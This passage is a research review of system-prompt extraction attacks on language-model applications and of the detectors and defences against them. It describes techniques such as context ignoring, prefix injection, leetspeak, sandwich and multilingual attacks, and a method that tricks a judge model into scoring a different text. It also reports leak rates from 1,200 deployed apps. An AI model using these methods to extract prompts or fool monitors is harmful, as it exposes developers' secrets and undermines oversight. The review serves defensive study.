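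The tester would also need to give each model a harmless text of similar length to translate. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that models are much less reliable at replying in the requested language when that language is low-resource. If a model can't translate a page of ordinary instructions into Basque, its failure to leak a prompt in Basque doesn't show that its defences work.

A leakage test would have to score answers by meaning, since word overlap misses a translated leak. *Minionese* translates answers back into English before a model judges whether they are refusals, and a leakage test could also translate answers first. It could then check each answer against a list of the prompt's rules and count how many the answer discloses. Bilingual readers should verify a sample, and a random code in the prompt would give a second measure that needs no translation.

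A tester would need roughly 200 prompts per language to distinguish a 10% leak rate from a 20% leak rate with reasonable confidence, assuming the results are independent. The 46 prompts in the Keysight study of formats would be too few.

Finally, the results should include the share of system prompts that leak in at least one language, since an attacker can try every language. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) calculated the equivalent figure for harmful tasks given to AI agents running on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next, and it was well above the rate for any single language. If attacks in ten languages each recover 5% of the system prompts, the combined share can range from 5%, if they all recover the same prompts, to 50%, if each recovers different ones.

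## Filters and detectors tested against several kinds of attack

Maiorano's layered filter did much worse in Portuguese than in English. A detector's performance can vary just as much from one English attack to another. Three studies report separate results for several kinds of extraction attack, but they classify the attacks differently. Gakh and Bahsi grouped attacks by technique. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared three styles of query. Nayan and colleagues grouped attacks by the method or program that produced them.

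### Three products and eleven classes of attack

Gakh and Bahsi tested three open-source detection products, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, on 1,000 harmless messages and 11,000 attacks, split equally into eleven classes. Five classes used one technique each: plain requests, context ignoring, context manipulation, prefix injection and altered spelling. The other six combined two to four techniques. Every attack had already worked on the document assistant described earlier, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

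Context manipulation here means putting a long row of repeated characters between the system prompt and the request. Altered spelling means writing the request in leetspeak, whereas the prompts in the Keysight tests asked for the answer in leetspeak.

The products combine several detection methods, which Gakh and Bahsi also measured separately:

| Method | How it works | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged |
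|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list (Rebuff) | Looks for phrases from known attacks | 33.0% | 0% |
| Similarity search (Rebuff) | Compares the message's meaning with a store of known attacks | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge (Rebuff) | Asks a language model how likely the message is to be an attack | 86.8% | 2.1% |
| Trained classifier (Vigil) | Uses a small model trained on labelled examples | 98.6% | 5.0% |
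| Trained classifier (LLM Guard) | Uses the same model with a lower cut-off | 99.9% | 12.7% |

Phrase lists mainly target context-ignoring attacks, and they missed some of those too. Vigil's list caught only 24.8% of all attacks, partly because it didn't include the word "disobey".

The GPT-4o judge mostly missed plain requests, context manipulation and altered spelling. It was best at detecting messages that combined several techniques. In Raccoon's tests, compound attacks were often better at getting past a defensive instruction, but here the extra techniques seem to have made the messages easier to recognise. An attacker facing both defences would have to balance getting past the instruction against avoiding detection by the judge.

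LLM Guard's classifier missed almost no attacks, but its false alarms would be a problem in practice. If one message in 100 were an attack, then out of 10,000 messages it would catch practically all 100 attacks but also flag about 1,260 of the 9,900 harmless messages. The false-alarm rate may be even higher in practice, because the harmless messages in the test were ordinary requests to a document assistant. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes harmless prompts worded like attacks, which are a harder test of whether a detector merely reacts to suspicious words.

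A judge is a language model, so an attack can work on it too. When Rebuff used GPT-3.5 Turbo as its judge, some prefix injections got it to answer with the dictated opening instead of a score, and some messages with context manipulation got it to reveal its own instructions. Gakh and Bahsi also wrote an ending for their attacks that led the judge to rate a different, harmless text. This worked even with GPT-4o as the judge, and the attack still extracted the application's prompt.

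The rule for combining methods also affects what a product misses. Vigil's classifier could raise an alarm only if the similarity search agreed, so it couldn't help with attacks unlike those in the store. Vigil flagged no harmless messages but caught 83.8% of the attacks. Rebuff raised an alarm if any one of its methods did, and it caught 98.1% of the attacks and flagged 3.4% of harmless messages. That result includes improvements by Gakh and Bahsi. They also chose several cut-offs using the same messages they then scored, so a fresh set of attacks would probably give somewhat worse figures.

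### One detector's average and its worst class

Rebuff's similarity search serves as the worked example because its results have the most useful breakdown. The table below shows those results before and after Gakh and Bahsi added attacks with altered spelling to its store. The last column shows results for a canary check, an output filter that looks for a random code placed in the system prompt.

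| Attack class | Similarity search | With altered-spelling examples added | Canary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 91.4% | 92.7% | 41% |
| Context ignoring | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Context manipulation | 71.2% | 75.9% | 71% |
| Prefix injection | 98.3% | 98.2% | 71% |
| Altered spelling | 71.8% | 99.7% | 42% |
| Ignoring + manipulation | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Ignoring + spelling | 94.0% | 100% | 80% |
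| Ignoring + manipulation + spelling | 85.3% | 100% | 84% |
| Prefix + ignoring | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Prefix + ignoring + spelling | 78.8% | 100% | 77% |
| All four techniques | 71.8% | 100% | 79% |

All the classes are the same size, so the original similarity search's average is the sum of its eleven scores divided by 11:

$$\frac{91.4+100+71.2+98.3+71.8+100+94.0+85.3+100+78.8+71.8}{11} = 87.5$$

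The search therefore missed 12.5% of the attacks on average, but it missed 28.8% of those with context manipulation, its worst class. If Gakh and Bahsi had tested only context ignoring, the easiest class, the search would have detected 100% of the attacks. A test with nine context-ignoring attacks for every one that used context manipulation would be nearly as misleading, because the search would detect 97.1% of them.

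The class of attack that a detector misses most often matters most, because an attacker can keep using it. If someone sends three different context-manipulation messages and the detector's misses are independent, at least one gets through 64% of the time.

Adding the altered-spelling examples raised the average to 97.0%. Detection of altered spelling alone rose from 71.8% to 99.7%, and detection of every combination that included it reached 100%. The new examples did little against the other techniques. Detection of context manipulation alone improved only to 75.9%, so almost a quarter of those attacks still got through.

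The canary check had different weak points. In its original form it caught at most 1% of any class, because the model recited its instructions but left out the code. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat the code as part of its instructions. They then added a line telling the model to include the code only if someone asked for those instructions, and the figures in the table come from that version. Even then, the check caught only 41% of plain requests, compared with 91.4% for the similarity search. Every attack in the collection had extracted the prompt before, so an audit that counts a leak only when a planted code appears may miss real leaks.

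The importance of a detector's weak points depends on the model it protects. Gakh and Bahsi sent the same 11,000 attacks to newer models, and about 2% worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prefix injection was the most successful class on GPT-4o, and the similarity search caught nearly all of those attacks. Claude was about equally vulnerable to plain requests, prefix injection, context manipulation and altered spelling, so the original similarity search would probably have left more of Claude's weaknesses exposed.

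### SPE-LLM: three queries and three defences

Das and colleagues tested defences that change the system prompt or check the model's answer. Their framework, SPE-LLM, uses three extraction queries. The first leads the model through a series of steps that ends with revealing the system prompt, and the second gives examples of good and bad answers. The third, the extended sandwich attack, puts the request between harmless questions, as the original sandwich attack does, but uses only one language. It ends with a reminder to print the exact text and nothing else.

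The framework also has three defences:

- Instruction defence adds a defensive instruction to the system prompt.
- Sandwich defence puts such instructions both before and after the system prompt. It shares only its name and layout with the sandwich attack.
- System prompt filtering is an output filter that looks for the whole prompt or a sufficiently long run of its words.

The researchers used 1,250 short system prompts, 200 longer ones and 254 brief role descriptions. They counted an extraction as successful if its semantic similarity to the original was at least 0.9.

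With any of the defences, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 leaked no more than 2% of the prompts in any test, although GPT-4 had leaked up to 99% without one. The three open models were less consistent. These are their results on the role descriptions:

| Model | Query | No defence | Output filter | Sandwich defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Steps | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3 | Examples | 92% | 7% | 0% |
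| Llama-3 | Extended sandwich | 67% | 32% | 0% |
| Falcon-3 | Steps | 85% | 2% | 0% |
| Falcon-3 | Examples | 82% | 7% | under 1% |
| Falcon-3 | Extended sandwich | 84% | 1% | under 1% |
| Gemma-2 | Steps | 83% | 15% | 61% |
| Gemma-2 | Examples | 68% | 2% | 48% |
| Gemma-2 | Extended sandwich | 82% | 21% | 52% |

On Llama-3, the output filter reversed the ranking of the queries. The step-by-step query was the most successful without a defence but failed completely with the filter, while the extended sandwich went from least successful to most successful. A tester who tried the filter against only the strongest query on the undefended model would have seen no leaks.

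One possible reason is that an answer can pass the filter by rewording a few phrases, yet remain close enough in meaning to count as a leak. This is easier when the prompt is a role description of a sentence or two, which has few long runs of words to match. On the two collections of longer prompts, the filter held every query to 5% or less on all the models.

The sandwich defence's effectiveness depended much more on the model. It stopped nearly all leaks on Llama-3 and Falcon-3 but left about half or more of the role descriptions exposed on Gemma-2. The download that Das and colleagues cite for Gemma-2 is TxGemma, a version specialised for drug research, so the result may not apply to ordinary Gemma models.

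Instruction defence also varied by model, but the published figures can't show whether it depended on the attack. In each of the 15 combinations of model and prompt collection, the figures are identical for all three queries. Ties are plausible in the seven combinations where the figure is zero, but the other figures range from 1% to 79%, and three different queries are very unlikely to have tied every time. The table probably repeats one measurement for each combination. If the figure for Falcon-3 on the role descriptions is right, the model leaked 79% of them with instruction defence and under 1% with sandwich defence, so finding one defensive instruction that works doesn't guarantee that another will.

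### AdvGuard: detecting a series of requests

All the defences so far judge one message or answer at a time. An attacker can instead send many requests, each of which looks fairly innocent, and refine them along the way. Nayan and colleagues designed a detector called AdvGuard for this situation. It sees the user's messages but not the system prompt or the model's answers, and it works in three stages:

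1. A trained classifier rates each message separately and blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided they are similar enough. Once a linked group contains 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high.
3. A small neural network examines the pattern and strength of the links in an unusual group. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

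The total in the second stage is the sum of the similarity scores on the links, where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between linked messages $i$ and $j$ in group $C$:

$$s_C = \sum_{(i,j)\in C} w_{ij}$$

Thirty versions of one request, joined by 29 links that each have a similarity of 0.8, would score 23.2. An ordinary user who asks two follow-up questions would produce two links and a score below 2. But someone who spends an hour polishing a cover letter could also get a high score, which is why AdvGuard has the third stage. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, this stage cut false alarms from 6.7% to 3.2% without missing any more attacks.

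Nayan and colleagues seem to have trained the neural network on four collections, three of them from research on jailbreaking. They describe the first stage's training data only as diverse datasets of prompt leakage. For the main test they used four other sources of attacks, which they call families:

- handwritten queries and paraphrases from the study by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito
- PromptFuzz, which makes random changes to existing attacks
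- PLeak, which optimises the wording of a query on substitute models
- LeakAgent, a model trained by trial and error to write extraction attacks

They mixed each attack family separately with five kinds of harmless traffic, at one attack for every nine harmless messages, and reported between 9,397 and 12,824 queries per mixture. The table shows the share of attacks caught, averaged over the five mixtures. It compares AdvGuard with LLM Guard and Prompt Guard 2, a later version of Meta's small classifier.

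| Attack family | Prompt Guard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' queries | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| PromptFuzz | 93% | 94% | 97% |
| PLeak | 57% | 78% | 97% |
| LeakAgent | 35% | 72% | 97% |

Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard did well on handwritten attacks and their variations, but much worse on PLeak and LeakAgent, which use a program to write attacks from scratch. LLM Guard had caught 99.9% of Gakh and Bahsi's attacks, but those also started from handwritten examples, so that result poorly predicted how it would do on PLeak and LeakAgent.

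AdvGuard's scores barely differ between attack families, and it flagged at most 3.4% of harmless messages. However, its second and third stages can't act until an attacker has sent 30 related messages, so the first stage has to catch any single well-chosen request. On its own, the first stage caught at least 95% of attacks from five separate collections, but only 69% when Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into ordinary conversations.

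They also put AdvGuard between the model and two of the programs, PLeak and LeakAgent, so that the programs could react to its refusals. The share of attempts that leaked an exact copy of the system prompt fell from between 73% and 95% to 1% or less. Partial leaks were harder to stop. Against LeakAgent on Qwen2.5, the average Rouge-L score was still 0.52, compared with 0.94 without a defence.

Every attack in these tests was in English. The second stage depends on a program that compares the meanings of messages, which might not recognise the same request in Finnish and Basque.

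### Leaving a family out of training

A detector learns whatever separates attacks from harmless messages in its training data, and wording is often the easiest thing to learn. Researchers commonly build a large collection by rewording a few original attacks. If they then split it at random, near-copies end up in both the training and the test data. A detector that has only memorised typical phrases will pass this test but miss an attack that uses none of them, such as a request for the system prompt as a YAML file.

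To get a better idea of how a detector handles new attacks, a tester can hold one family of attacks out of the training data and then test the detector on it. Repeating this for each family gives a separate score for each, and the lowest score shows where the detector depends most on having seen examples.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read messages from 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. One collection consisted of attempts to extract a password from a system prompt. A classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B identified 99.5% of these attempts when its training data included other examples from the collection, but 79.4% when Fomin left the whole collection out of training.

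The password collection also shows how a detector can learn a shortcut. Every message in it was an attack, and Fomin put the same system prompt, about a secret password, in front of each one. A classifier could do well on the ordinary split by recognising that prompt, without learning anything about extraction. Fomin found that another classifier could identify a message's collection 96.6% of the time, so there are many such clues. He tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

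Shortcuts may also explain some contradictory scores. Prompt Guard 2 caught 100% of the password attacks in Fomin's tests, but only 35% of LeakAgent's attacks in tests by Nayan and colleagues. Both sets consist of extraction attacks, so a high score on one doesn't show that a detector recognises extraction in general.

Nayan and colleagues trained AdvGuard's neural network on three of the four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been held out once. It caught at least 99.9% of the attacks every time, with no false alarms on about 2,000 test groups per round.

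This is good evidence that the third stage doesn't rely on wording, which isn't part of its input. But the network's input does include how similar the messages are, and all four families send many related requests. Leaving out PLeak removes its queries from the training data, but the other families still provide examples of the repetition that makes it detectable. The test therefore doesn't show how AdvGuard would handle someone who changes approach with every message, or who succeeds at the first attempt. Holding out a technique, such as formatting requests, would also test the first stage, which does process the wording.

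A detector trained on one type of attack can work well on others. *BASIS* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which researchers trained a detector on one type of prompt injection at a time and tested it on all six types in the study. It separated attacks from clean text almost perfectly in every case. Several of these types probably differ mainly in how they introduce the injected instruction, so a detector that recognises the instruction would work on all of them. The result concerns injection in general, and a translated or encoded extraction request might differ more.

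Compound attacks complicate a held-out test because one technique can appear under several labels. In Gakh and Bahsi's collection, context ignoring is part of seven of the eleven classes. Removing only the class named "context ignoring" would leave 6,000 examples of the technique in the training data. A tester would have to remove all seven classes and set the detector's cut-off without them.

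## Leaks from 1,200 deployed applications and a test of seven defences

Most of the tests described so far ran on models that researchers had set up themselves. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked 1,200 publicly available applications and extracted system prompt content from 1,064 of them (89%). They then tested seven defences on three open models and developed one of their own.

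### Six platforms, 200 applications each

The applications came from OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. Yang and colleagues picked 200 from each platform, with a range of popularity, functions and categories. An application on GPT Store or Poe consists mostly of a system prompt, while the other four platforms also let developers add tools and workflows. The paper identifies the platforms only by letter, so we can't tell whether the simpler applications leaked more.

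| Platform | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that leaked, of 200 | 178 | 181 | 186 | 162 | 170 | 187 |
| Leakage rate | 89.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 93.5% |

The researchers took their attacks from public collections and sent each one ten times. An application apparently counted as leaking if even one attack worked, so the rates are for an attacker who tries a whole collection. Because the paper doesn't report which attacks worked on which applications, we can't tell from the rates whether resistance to one kind of attack predicts resistance to another.

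Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a similar rate, with 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to extraction.

### Confirming a leak without the true prompt

Yang and colleagues had no original prompts to compare with the answers. When a developer had given contact details, they asked the developer whether the extracted text was genuine. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same attack produced text with the same meaning in at least seven of its ten attempts and two researchers then confirmed the leak independently.

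The researchers contacted 368 developers, about a third as many as the 1,064 leaking applications, and the paper doesn't report how many confirmed a leak. The evidence for most of these leaks therefore probably comes only from the repeated attempts.

That check can err in either direction. An attack that extracts the prompt six times out of ten fails it, although a real attacker needs only one success. Invented text would pass if it were consistent, which is most likely when the application has a short, predictable role. Specific details are harder to invent. One travel planner disclosed an access key for the map service Amap, and the developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers, which is good evidence that the key was real.

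Published prompt text can be genuine even if the model didn't disclose it. In October 2026, the Chinese technology site ITHome reported that a pseudonymous prompt collector, elder_plinius, claimed to have extracted 294,000 characters of instructions and tool definitions from GPT-6 Sol Codex. (Yang and colleagues took some of their attacks from this collector's public archive.) Critics quoted in the article replied that the text came from files on the collector's own computer and that traces of it were in OpenAI's public Codex repository. Another said that the collector had recorded the traffic between the program and OpenAI's servers. If any of them is right, the text could be accurate without showing how well the model resists extraction.

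### Defensive instructions in 52% of the leaking applications

About 52% of the leaking applications had a defensive instruction in their system prompt. To judge whether such instructions help, we would also need to know how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had one, but their prompts stayed hidden.

If 52% of the 1,064 leaking applications had an instruction, about 553 had one and 511 did not.

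| Assumption about the 136 that didn't leak | Leakage rate with an instruction | Leakage rate without |
|---|---|---|
| All had an instruction | 80% | 100% |
| None had an instruction | 100% | 79% |

Given this figure, the instructions may have protected anywhere from none to a fifth of the applications that used them. Even on the most favourable assumption, about 80% of those applications leaked in response to at least one attack.

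Comparing the two groups directly would also be unreliable, because developers who add an instruction may differ from those who don't. They may have more to hide, or use a different platform. And if an instruction stopped nine attacks out of ten but the tenth succeeded, the application would still count as leaking. Measuring the instruction's effect would require sending the same attacks to the same application with and without it.

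### A planted secret as a second measure

In Nevan, the 363-model audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, the researchers could easily confirm a leak because they had planted the secret code themselves. Seventeen of the models couldn't be tested with text, and 86% of the rest disclosed the code.

This is close to the 89% for deployed applications, but the two studies counted different things. Nevan counts each model once, while Yang and colleagues may have attacked dozens of applications that shared a model. Yang and colleagues would also count a leak when a model recites its instructions but leaves out the code, which Nevan does not.

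The code was also meaningless, since the system prompt called it secret but didn't say that it opened anything. A model might be less likely to reveal the same 16 characters if the prompt described them as the password to a customer database, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with secrets of that kind. They take a success to show only that the model followed a user's request over an explicit instruction from the developer at least once, and a failure means that the attacks they tried didn't work, not that others would fail.

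### What leaked, and whether it should have been secret

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked prompts by type. One prompt could contain several.

| Type of content | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| Functional logic: the application's task and rules | 100% |
| Workflows: tool calls, their names and their inputs | 5.1% |
| Knowledge base: private documents | 4.7% |
| Developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address | 2.9% |
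| Access secrets, such as keys and private addresses for online services | 1.6% |
| Sensitive internal instructions, mostly Platform A's rules against attacks | 0.8% |

One response to these leaks is that nobody should have treated the prompts as secret. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an early version of this argument, that system prompts are not "secret sauce" because the model can expose them so easily. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* in its list of the main risks for applications built on language models. According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, the OWASP guidance warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control, and it tells developers to keep access keys and database passwords out of it.

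This is plainly right for access secrets. The 1.6% amounts to about 17 applications, and their developers could have avoided the problem without any defence against extraction. The travel planner's model only needed to output a route request, and ordinary program code could have held the Amap key and contacted the map service. No model needed its developer's home address either.

The advice also works for most of the workflow information, provided the tools check permissions themselves. Yang and colleagues mention a flaw in Windsurf, a programming assistant, that let attackers use a leaked prompt to misuse a tool and steal configuration files. The attackers learned what to target from the prompt, but the attack depended on an insufficiently protected tool.

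Functional logic is harder to deal with, because the model can't follow rules it doesn't have. For this logic, following the OWASP guidance means accepting that competitors may read the prompt. xAI can publish the prompts for Grok with little commercial risk, because a competitor who copied them would still lack the model. A small developer whose prompt is most of the product would lose commercially from a leak even if it created no security risk, and so still has a reason to want a defence that works.

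### LeakBench

To test defences, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called LeakBench from 50 system prompts in public collections. It has 200 attacks for each model and about 100 ordinary requests for each prompt, or roughly 5,000 in all. The ordinary requests show whether a defence stops the application from doing its job. The attacks fall into three categories:

- attacks that people had shared in open-source security communities
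- handwritten attacks from research papers, such as plain requests and context ignoring, used alone and in combination
- computer-optimised attacks from PLeak

These categories describe where an attack came from, not its technique, so a context-ignoring message could belong to either of the first two. The paper also gives each defence one score per model, covering all the attacks. A defence that stopped the handwritten attacks but failed against PLeak's could therefore score the same as one that did the reverse. Such a gap is quite possible, because Prompt Guard 2 did much worse against PLeak than against handwritten queries in the tests of AdvGuard.

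LeakBench's results show that a prompt-injection detector may not work against prompt leakage. DataSentinel, which is designed to recognise injected instructions that hijack a model's task, caught only 38.3% of the attacks. Many of these attacks asked the model to read out or analyse earlier text, so they contained no obvious attempt to change its task.

The three models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, were all small. GPT-4.1 gave each answer to an attack a leak score from 1 to 10, with higher scores for answers more similar to the true prompt. It also gave each answer to an ordinary request a usefulness score from 1 to 10, based on how well the answer followed the system prompt.

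### Seven defences and their cost

Four of the seven defences add text to the system prompt. They come from *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, the study of how models copy their prompts.

- Random insertion scatters rare or irrelevant tokens around the prompt.
- Repeated prefix puts a long, meaningless repetition in front of it.
- Fake prompt adds a conspicuous decoy for the attacker to extract.
- Only local lookup tells the model to refer only to short stretches of text, for example no more than 20 words.

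The fifth, PromptKeeper, checks the answer. The other two, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, replace the text of the system prompt with numbers that have a similar effect on the model. The table includes a plain defensive instruction for comparison. A good defence has a low leak score and a high usefulness score.

| Defence | Leak: Llama-2 | Leak: Llama-3.1 | Leak: Mistral | Usefulness: Llama-2 | Usefulness: Llama-3.1 | Usefulness: Mistral |
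|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain defensive instruction | 4.73 | 6.14 | 5.76 | 7.29 | 7.64 | 6.64 |
| Random insertion | 5.37 | 6.02 | 5.40 | 7.24 | 7.13 | 6.00 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.66 | 5.63 | 5.67 | 7.40 | 7.42 | 6.26 |
| Fake prompt | 5.51 | 6.20 | 5.25 | 7.11 | 7.21 | 6.30 |
| Only local lookup | 6.08 | 7.09 | 6.39 | 7.63 | 7.59 | 7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 | 5.85 | 2.53 | 3.99 | 5.57 | 4.45 |
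| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 | 1.12 | – | 4.34 | 5.34 | – |
| SysVec | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.95 | 3.98 | 4.36 | 4.13 |

With the four defences that add text, the applications stayed useful but leaked heavily. None of these defences had a lower leak score than the plain instruction, averaged over the three models. The main results include no scores for models without a defence, so they don't show how much protection the plain instruction gave.

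**PromptKeeper.** Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, wanted an output filter that didn't depend on shared words. Their filter uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. For a system prompt $p$, a query $q$ and an answer $r$ of $n$ tokens, it calculates the average

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(r_t \mid p, q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Before deployment, the developer collects typical values of $M$ for answers written with the system prompt and for answers written without it. If a new answer fits the first group too well, PromptKeeper treats it as a leak. It then discards the answer, replaces the system prompt with a harmless dummy of the same length, and has the model answer again.

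A refusal would be simpler, but it could help the attacker. Suppose an email assistant has a secret limit of 100 words, and the attacker asks it to state different limits in turn. If the filter blocks only the statements close to 100, the attacker can infer the limit from the refusals. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this on a version of their filter that returned nothing when it detected a leak. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues saw behaviour in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro that might let an attacker test guesses in a similar way, although they never got the complete code from it.

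In its inventors' own tests, PromptKeeper almost completely stopped hostile queries from leaking the prompt. With 16 such queries on Llama-3.1-8B, the average semantic similarity between answer and prompt was 91.0 without a defence and 73.1 with PromptKeeper, compared with 73.2 when the model had no system prompt to leak. With a simpler filter, the average was 78.7, partly because the filter measured similarity with a program trained mainly on English and missed translations into French.

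PromptKeeper was less effective against innocent questions. Jiang and colleagues also tested it against an attack that reconstructs the prompt from an application's answers to many questions about what it can do. On Llama, PromptKeeper reduced similarity from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 for a model with no prompt. It removed all of the measurable leakage through hostile queries, but only about three quarters of the leakage through ordinary ones on Llama and closer to three fifths on Mistral.

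PromptKeeper did much worse in LeakBench, even though LeakBench used the same versions of Llama-3.1 and Mistral. Its leak score on Llama-3.1 was 5.85, no better than some of the defences that only add text. The paper doesn't explain this result, but the different prompts and attacks may be the reason. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to PromptKeeper's assumption that harmless answers have fairly similar values of $M$. The answers to LeakBench's open-ended requests varied widely, so the filter raised more false alarms. A more basic difficulty is that any answer that closely follows the system prompt also depends on it, and the filter is meant to detect that dependence.

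PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token in the answer. A developer who runs an open model has these probabilities, but many commercial services disclose only some of them.

**PromptObfuscation and SysVec.** A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt supplies such vectors directly, and they needn't correspond to any words. PromptObfuscation, from *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), adjusts a soft prompt until the model gives the same answers to a set of sample questions as it would with the original system prompt. An attacker who extracted the soft prompt would get nothing readable. SysVec, from *You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025), applies the same idea by adding vectors to the model's intermediate layers.

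Both had leak scores close to the minimum on the Llama models, but their usefulness was far below that of the plain instruction. Yang and colleagues attribute the low usefulness to the sample questions, which can't cover everything a complicated system prompt does. PromptObfuscation may also have done worse because they followed one of its published configurations and trained it on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that has little to do with LeakBench's tasks. They didn't test it on Mistral because that model lacks the fixed markers it needs.

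### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues wanted to know why a model disregards a defensive instruction that it has plainly received. For each answer, they calculated the share of the model's attention that went to the defensive instruction and not to the attack:

$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention on the tokens of the defensive instruction, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is the average on the tokens of the attack. A value of 0.5 means the instruction and the attack received equal attention per token. For each of the three models, the researchers combined 10 system prompts, 200 attacks and 100 defensive instructions into 200,000 cases.

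Successful attacks tended to have lower values than failed ones. The difference appeared at the first token of the answer, before the model had written anything that could influence what followed. Yang and colleagues call this shift away from the defensive instruction "attention drift". It is consistent with the earlier evidence that the opening of an answer largely determines whether the model refuses, and it could apply to attacks that don't dictate an opening.

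They traced the difference through the model's attention calculation, which first scores every earlier token by how well it matches what the model is about to write. The attack's tokens scored slightly higher on average, presumably because an answer should normally address the user's latest request. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention. Because softmax is exponential, it enlarges small differences between high scores and reduces low scores to almost nothing.

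The published averages explain only a modest gap. In the paper's approximation, the ratio of attention per token depends on the proportion of tokens with a non-negative score, $\rho$, and the average of those scores, $\mu$:

$$\frac{A_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{def}}} \approx \frac{\rho_{\text{adv}}}{\rho_{\text{def}}} \, e^{\mu_{\text{adv}} - \mu_{\text{def}}}$$

For Llama-2, this gives (1.537 / 1.388) × e^(0.335 − 0.242), or about 1.2. The ratio is also about 1.2 for Llama-3.1 and about 1.6 for Mistral. A much larger gap would have to come from a few tokens with scores well above the average.

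It is also unclear how far attention drift causes leaks. A model that is about to comply would attend more to the request than to the instruction to refuse, whatever made it comply. To test this, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the leaks stop.

### AREA

Yang and colleagues' own defence, Attention Re-Anchoring or AREA, comes close to such an experiment. It keeps the system prompt and the defensive instruction as text and adds a soft prompt of eight vectors after them. Training adjusts only these vectors, to make the following total as small as possible:

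$$\lambda_t L_t + \lambda_b L_b + \lambda_u L_u$$

$L_t$ is small when the first token of the answer attends more to the defensive instruction than to the user's message. $L_b$ is small when the model answers an attack with the exact refusal that the instruction prescribes. $L_u$ is small when the model's answers to ordinary questions stay close to its undefended answers. The weights $\lambda$ set the relative importance of the three terms.

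| Model | Leak score | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 1.57 | 6.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.40 | 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.06 | 6.27 |

AREA leaked slightly more than SysVec on all three models but remained much more useful. Training took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 12 to 30 minutes for SysVec and 31 to 39 for PromptObfuscation. Yang and colleagues report that AREA also had the best balance between preventing leaks and staying useful on four other models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters.

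That balance is a combined score that weights security and usefulness equally, which won't suit every developer. On Llama-2, the plain instruction scores 0.55 and SysVec 0.54, although the instruction's leak score is more than four times as high. A developer with a valuable prompt might reasonably choose SysVec.

Removing $L_b$, the part of AREA's training that teaches refusal, made Llama-3.1 leak clearly more. Removing $L_t$, which directs attention, did somewhat less damage, and the model sometimes refused at first and then followed the attack anyway. Directing attention therefore seems to contribute to AREA's success, but practice at refusing contributed at least as much.

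AREA was trained to refuse using only 20 attacks, so its low leak scores on 200 others suggest that the protection carried over to new messages. Some of the 200 may have resembled the training attacks, because the study by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito supplied both the training attacks and one of the handwritten types in LeakBench.

In another test, three agents ran on a larger model, Qwen3-30B, and held multi-turn conversations. One played a character, one followed a long list of rules, and one looked up documents. AREA and PromptObfuscation both reduced leaks in all three. AREA also preserved normal behaviour in all three, but PromptObfuscation preserved it only in the agent that played a character. The software for building the agents didn't accept soft prompts, so the researchers first converted their vectors into ordinary tokens.

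The paper breaks down results by technique only in a test of attacks designed against AREA. GPT-5.4 wrote 30 messages of each type, and the researchers tried them on Llama-3.1-8B. They decoded any encoded answers before scoring them.

| Attack | Leak score without a defence | Leak score with AREA |
|---|---|---|
| Request worded to resemble the defensive instruction | 7.54 | 1.17 |
| Long harmless text before the request | 6.93 | 1.22 |
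| Request for the prompt in an encoding | 6.09 | 1.00 |
| Order not to begin with the prescribed refusal | 6.29 | 1.34 |

AREA worked almost equally well against all four types of attack, including encodings, which its 20 training attacks may not have covered. However, this comparison is with no defence, so some of the protection may come from the defensive instruction that AREA includes.

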